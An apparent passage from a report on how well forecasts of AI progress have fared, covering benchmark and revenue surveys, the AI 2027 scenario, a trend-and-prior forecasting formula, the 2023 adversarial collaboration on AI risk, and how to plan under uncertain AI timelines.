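Not every group underestimated the pace of AI progress. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people replied. Most were early in their careers, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

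| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human reference score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
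| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On benchmarks, the survey's respondents did far better than the tournament's participants, with one forecast too high, two nearly exact and two too low. But they were forecasting only a year ahead, and some were lucky enough to answer after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was still open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3 had already passed the median FrontierMath score that earlier respondents predicted for the end of 2025. If the survey had closed a few weeks earlier, its FrontierMath result would look much like LEAP's.

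Their revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, because of two errors. First, the survey's starting figure was out of date, since the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. This accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and a forecaster can avoid this kind of error with an hour's research. The other factor of 1.4 comes from underestimating growth. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, and revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

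Respondents also underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and similar dangers from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Respondents overestimated public concern about AI. Epoch AI suggests that technologists tend to overestimate how much attention other people pay to their field.

Forecasts about the wider economy have been accurate so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This fits the argument from electricity, but most people who expect AGI within a few years made the same forecast, so its success does not favour either side.

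In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions after ChatGPT's release and found that, on the whole, the researchers had neither overestimated nor underestimated progress. Researchers surveyed a year after that release seem to have felt differently. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, reports that their dates for human-level performance were one to five decades earlier than those in the 2022 survey.

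Todd thinks the *AI 2027* scenario, which many people regarded as extreme, is one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. He cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after its release in April 2025 would happen between about June 2027 and February 2028. The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected $38 billion a year for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

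This record has a few weaknesses. The forecasters graded themselves, and their estimate averages measures that disagree. The scenario was also many times too high on Naam's measure of real work inside OpenAI and Google. Most of the predictions that have resolved come from the scenario's early part, which doesn't depend on AI taking over AI research. Events have hardly tested the later part, which made the scenario famous.

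Todd's account of his own forecasts is useful because he explains what went wrong. He had placed his estimates between the old trend and the new one, and he had misread benchmark scores. Such scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like one from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were better. His review still has a slant that readers should allow for. He chose which forecasts to include, and a finding that everyone was too slow suits him because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

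### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Todd found only one group that mostly expected too much, the leaders of AI companies, and he thinks they were modestly off. When they said something would happen in six months, assuming it would take six to eighteen months would have worked quite well.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. Of five prominent predictions that it had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about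 forecasts in general. The two verdicts are also compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late is wrong if graded yes or no, but only slightly off if graded by how far it missed the date.

None of these leaders attached a probability, so we can't say how wrong they were. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, also gave no probabilities for the 69 predictions of its own that it has published and graded. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. We can't judge that 48% success rate without knowing whether the predictions were long shots or near-certainties.

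People who distrust forecasts of AGI often point to the 1950s and 1960s, when the founders of the field promised too much. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and confirmed the optimism. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected an intelligence explosion in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994.

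Yet the field as a whole was less optimistic than its most quoted members. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. The notorious quotation in which Marvin Minsky promises a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years comes from a magazine article full of errors, and Minsky denied saying it. Simon claimed that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he also described jobs that people would still do better. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of a well-known collection of AI forecasts came from just three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

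The claim that "AI forecasters are always too optimistic" therefore rests on few independent cases. The early failures are better evidence about forecasts based on philosophical priors. Many of the founders of AI believed that anyone who understood how great chess is played would understand the core of human thought, and they expected the rest to follow quickly. That belief led them to predict dates that were too early. Philosophical priors also led to dates that were too late, when others later assumed that machines lack original ideas.

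### Comparing methods and not just people

Nearly all of this evidence compares groups of people. A superforecaster may have extended a trend on one question and relied on a base rate on the next, and we can't tell which from the scores. Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation as a method in their study of technology costs, but they did not compare it with forecasts people made from general views.

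The written reasons in the AI Digest survey are the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two kinds of forecast. Epoch AI read several dozen of them. It thinks the median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low partly because respondents stressed how hard the test was and did not extend the existing trend. Some also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, where the median was too high, some respondents had argued that scores usually climb quickly to the ceiling once they start to rise. Both groups relied on plausible general rules that failed on the benchmark in question. This is weak evidence, since few people gave reasons and Epoch AI knew the results when it read them.

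We can also extrapolate FrontierMath scores to 2026, using the odds of success so that the curve levels off near 100%. The best score was 2% before o3, 24% with o3 and 40.7% a year later. If the odds grow in 2026 by the same factor as they did from 24% to 40.7%, the score reaches 60% by the end of the year. If we measure the growth from 2% instead, it reaches 96%. The actual score was 94% by September. Both forecasts would have been more accurate than the panel's, which suggests that extrapolation was the better method here. But they differ by 36 points depending on whether the trend starts just before o3 or with it, and a forecaster could only have chosen between them by judgement.

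Recent scores are even less useful for choosing between long-run views. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk in the 2022 tournament were all close to zero.

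Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument between the two sides, with incentives to persuade, hardly changed anyone's views. They think that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely about distant events because nobody would ever check those forecasts. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern would also fit a sincere belief that the danger comes late.

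The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One of them asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the odds in favour of the experts rise ninefold. If he doesn't, they fall by only about 8%, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

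## Combining trend and prior in a forecast that can be checked

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between a trend and a prior, because one formula uses both:

P(event) = P(trend holds) × P(event if it holds) + P(trend breaks) × P(event if it breaks)

The rule for combining a trend with a prior has the same form as the rule for doubtful arguments, with a trend in place of the argument. The trend's record helps estimate the chance that the trend holds. The other two inputs depend more on the forecaster's prior. They are how likely the event is once the trend reaches some threshold (the bridge assumption) and how likely it is without the trend.

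Here is an invented case. The event is that by the end of 2028 AI succeeds at half of the year-long software projects that real customers commission. The trend holds if METR's time horizon reaches a working year by then. The forecaster gives this 78%, the Lindy rule's figure for a seven-year-old trend that has to last two more years. They think there is a 50% chance that success on METR's tasks would carry over to real projects, and a 5% chance that AI manages the projects even if the horizon falls short. The forecast is

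0.78 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.05 = 0.401

or about 40%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event if the trend holds (bridge assumption) | 20% | 16.7% |
| | 80% | 63.5% |
| Trend holds | 60% | 32.0% |
| | 90% | 45.5% |
| Event if the trend breaks | 0% | 39.0% |
| | 20% | 43.4% |

The bridge assumption matters most here. Even someone certain that the trend will hold could only forecast 50%, so a long argument about METR's chart would not address most of what is in dispute. The trend would matter more than the bridge if the forecaster were 95% sure that success would carry over. Each percentage point added to the probability that the trend holds would then raise the forecast by 0.9 points, and each point added to the bridge would raise it by only 0.78.

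"Breaks" has to mean that the horizon falls short, not that growth speeds up. The 50% has to be the chance given that AI has already reached a one-year horizon on METR's tasks, and AI that had done so would probably be better at many other things too. The 78% is too high, because only the faster growth since 2024 would reach a year in time, and the Lindy rule gives that growth about a 60% chance of lasting long enough.

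### Finding out what two people disagree about

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same event, and their probabilities differ by almost 50 percentage points. They write down their inputs, and then Ana tries Ben's inputs in her own forecast, one at a time.

| | Trend holds | Event if it holds | Event if it breaks | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 78% | 80% | 5% | 63.5% |
| Ben | 60% | 20% | 5% | 14.0% |
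| Ana with Ben's view of the trend | 60% | 80% | 5% | 50.0% |
| Ana with Ben's bridge assumption | 78% | 20% | 5% | 16.7% |

They would still be 36 points apart if Ben completely won the argument about the trend, but less than three points apart if he won the one about real projects. They should therefore look for evidence on how AI does with real customers.

The same exercise can reveal a disagreement between people whose forecasts match. Someone who gives the trend 95% and the bridge 40% will forecast 38%, and someone who gives them 50% and 75% will forecast about the same. If the horizon does reach a year, the first person's forecast will rise to 40% and the second's to 75%.

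### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) applied a calculation of this kind to a real dispute. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were 11 sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

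Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the question and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion explains only part of the change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the policy response to AI, and GPT-4 had come out just before the project began.

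Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the list the other side gave.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. The crux that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this crux with a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

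| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by the end of 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Overall forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |

The finding would widen the gap between them, and its absence would narrow it. Using a combined 22% chance of the finding, we get an expected gap of 21.5 points, only about 5% smaller than before.

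Blake and Yael can exchange inputs, as Ana and Ben did, to see why the crux explains so little of their disagreement. If Blake adopted Yael's 31.5% for the crux, Blake's overall forecast would still be 0.20%. If Blake kept the 15% but adopted Yael's two estimates of catastrophe, the forecast would rise to 21%. Nearly all of their disagreement is about how dangerous AI will be, whichever way the crux resolves.

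The two groups differed in much the same way. Both thought that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of very bad outcomes, their median probabilities were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

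Rosenberg and colleagues connect these differences to what this report calls philosophical priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to arguments with several steps. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that the concerned group may need long arguments, because anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, however good the reason for making them.

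Some popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. For example, learning whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 would not have changed either group's median forecast.

These results come from 22 people whom the researchers chose for their strong disagreements, and most forecasts about cruxes took about ten minutes each. The researchers also considered one crux at a time, so several surprises together might move people much further. But the lack of movement fits what Karger and colleagues found in the 2022 tournament. Adversarial collaborations in science have mixed results too. In a survey of scholars who had taken part, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

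### What a forecast should state

Intelligence analysts also have to make judgements that other people can check. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong, and say how a judgement differs from earlier ones. The rules are weaker on probabilities, because they let analysts use words instead of numbers. "Unlikely" covers 20% to 45%, so it would describe both the 40% and the 32% in the invented case.

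For AI, a defensible forecast should state:

1. The event, the deadline, and who will judge the outcome on what evidence.
2. A full distribution. For a date, this means the probability by each of several years, with some left over for "later or never". For a quantity, it means at least a low, a middle and a high percentile.
3. The source of each input, including the ones that are only the forecaster's judgement.
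4. The deciding assumption, with the forecast at both ends of its plausible range.
5. A simple baseline, such as the trend extended without adjustment, so that readers can later see whether the forecaster's judgement helped.
6. Early signs for and against, and how far each would move the forecast.
7. A dated record of revisions that keeps the old figures.

A forecaster may have no good basis for estimating one of the inputs. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability hides this. Its example is a die that certainly has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. In the invented case, a forecaster who could only place the bridge assumption between 20% and 80% would report a range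 from 17% to 63%. The range is informative, but scoring rules for yes-or-no forecasts need one number, so it is better to publish both the range and a single estimate.

People often make claims like this one:

"AI will soon be able to handle big software projects on its own."

Nobody could show that it was wrong, because "soon", "big" and "handle" have no agreed meaning. Written to the standard above, it might read:

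"Each December from 2027, five software managers with no stake in an AI company will choose 20 unpublished projects that real customers commissioned, each of which took one experienced developer about a year. The best AI system that the public can buy will get each customer's original request and may ask the customer questions. The event happens the first time the managers would accept at least 10 of the 20 results."

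I give this a 4% chance by the end of 2027, 40% by 2028, 60% by 2030 and 75% by 2035. The 40% starts from the Lindy rule, which gives a 78% chance that METR's time horizon reaches a year by 2028. If it does, I judge there is a 50% chance that success carries over to real projects. If it doesn't, I give the event a 5% chance. The forecast depends most on the 50% estimate. Lowering it to 20% would make the 2028 forecast 17%, and raising it to 80% would make it 63%. My baseline is METR's trend with no allowance for the difference between its tasks and real projects, which gives 79%.

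"By December 2027 I expect to learn whether AI's time horizon on real requests is at least a quarter of its horizon on METR's tasks. I think there is an even chance that it is. If it is, I will raise my forecast to 63%, and if it isn't, I will lower it to 17%. I made this forecast on 5 December 2026 and will add any changes below, with dates and reasons."

The two planned revisions average 40%, so the forecaster does not expect the estimate to move in either direction. Publishing the inputs also makes the forecast easier to learn from. If METR's horizon reaches a year in 2028 and AI still fails the managers' test, the bridge assumption is probably wrong. If nobody organises the test, we can still score the 78% estimate.

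### Acting on a weak forecast

A forecast can meet this standard and still be poor. Titotal, a physicist, thinks that forecasts as weak as the *AI 2027* timelines model should not guide important choices. Titotal wants a model to have either a strong theory behind it or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and found neither. To show how many different forecasts could be fitted to the data, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data points. Their predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never. Titotal doesn't object to "shoddy toy models" as an exercise, but had seen people base life decisions on this one. Titotal advises making plans that can survive extreme uncertainty about AI and avoiding actions that would backfire badly if the forecast is wrong.

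AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) answers that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Eli Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a whole career. Someone who ignores AGI because it is speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, while someone who avoids all major commitments because the future is uncertain is acting as if it could be close. Lifland adds that "extreme uncertainty" could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, or it could mean giving some weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies, which would lead to very different plans. The forecasters think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

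I think Lifland is right that every such decision implies a probability, but whether a flawed model improves the decision depends on whether its errors are large enough to change what someone should do. Suppose a law degree costs $200,000 in fees and lost earnings and later brings in an extra $500,000, unless AI makes it worthless. The degree is worth taking if the chance that AI makes it worthless is below 60%.

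If we pretend that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would make the degree worthless, the student should go to law school whether we use the *AI 2027* model's original 55% or the corrected 30%, so the model's errors don't change the decision. But if the degree brings in only $350,000, the limit, meaning the highest probability at which law school is still worthwhile, falls to 43%. A student who relied on the original 55% would then have stayed away because of the model's errors. Working out the limit before looking at any forecast shows how accurate the forecast needs to be.

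The forecasters also compare their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which armies find useful even though nobody can predict a war in detail. This is a good defence of the *AI 2027* story, since a story can help people prepare for something they think has only a 10% chance, but a weaker one of the timelines model, which was meant to estimate how likely the early dates were.

### Planning for a range of dates

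Both sides recommend plans that work under uncertainty, and the uncertainty is large. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts point to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while the LEAP panel's median expert forecasts AGI in 2050. The milestones differ, but not by enough to explain a 23-year gap. Someone with no special reason to trust either group should give real weight to both early and late dates, and plan for the whole range instead of its midpoint.

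Planning this way often makes the exact date less important. Suppose a foundation can fund either a five-year programme to train researchers or a one-year project worth half as much, and the short project would certainly finish in time. If there is a 20% chance that AI transforms the field before the programme ends and makes it worthless, the programme's expected value is 80% of its full value, so it is still the better choice. The same is true at any probability below 50%, so two trustees who estimate 10% and 40% should both choose the programme.

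The comparison changes if the short project is most useful when AI arrives early. It could then be worth much more than usual, because people would have little time to prepare and few others would have done the work. Similarly, a government might spend money on an emergency plan for 2028 that it will probably never use. If the forecast ranges from 2028 to 2050, the government can't plan only for 2050 or wait until the date is certain, because most of the useful options would be gone by then.

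Which preparations are useful depends on when AI transforms the world. By 2040 other companies may lead the field, other governments will be in office, and AI may rely on methods nobody uses today. An agreement tailored to the companies that lead in 2026 could be valuable if the transformation comes in 2028 but irrelevant if it comes in 2040. Training people, building institutions and doing basic research take longer to produce results, but their value depends less on who is in charge now.

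Some choices have no good compromise. A student who expects AI to transform the world within three years might leave university to work on safety now, while one who expects it in thirty might finish a doctorate. Leaving halfway through the doctorate would serve neither of them well. A foundation can fund both kinds of people, but each student has to choose, and the right choice depends partly on which kind of work already has enough people.
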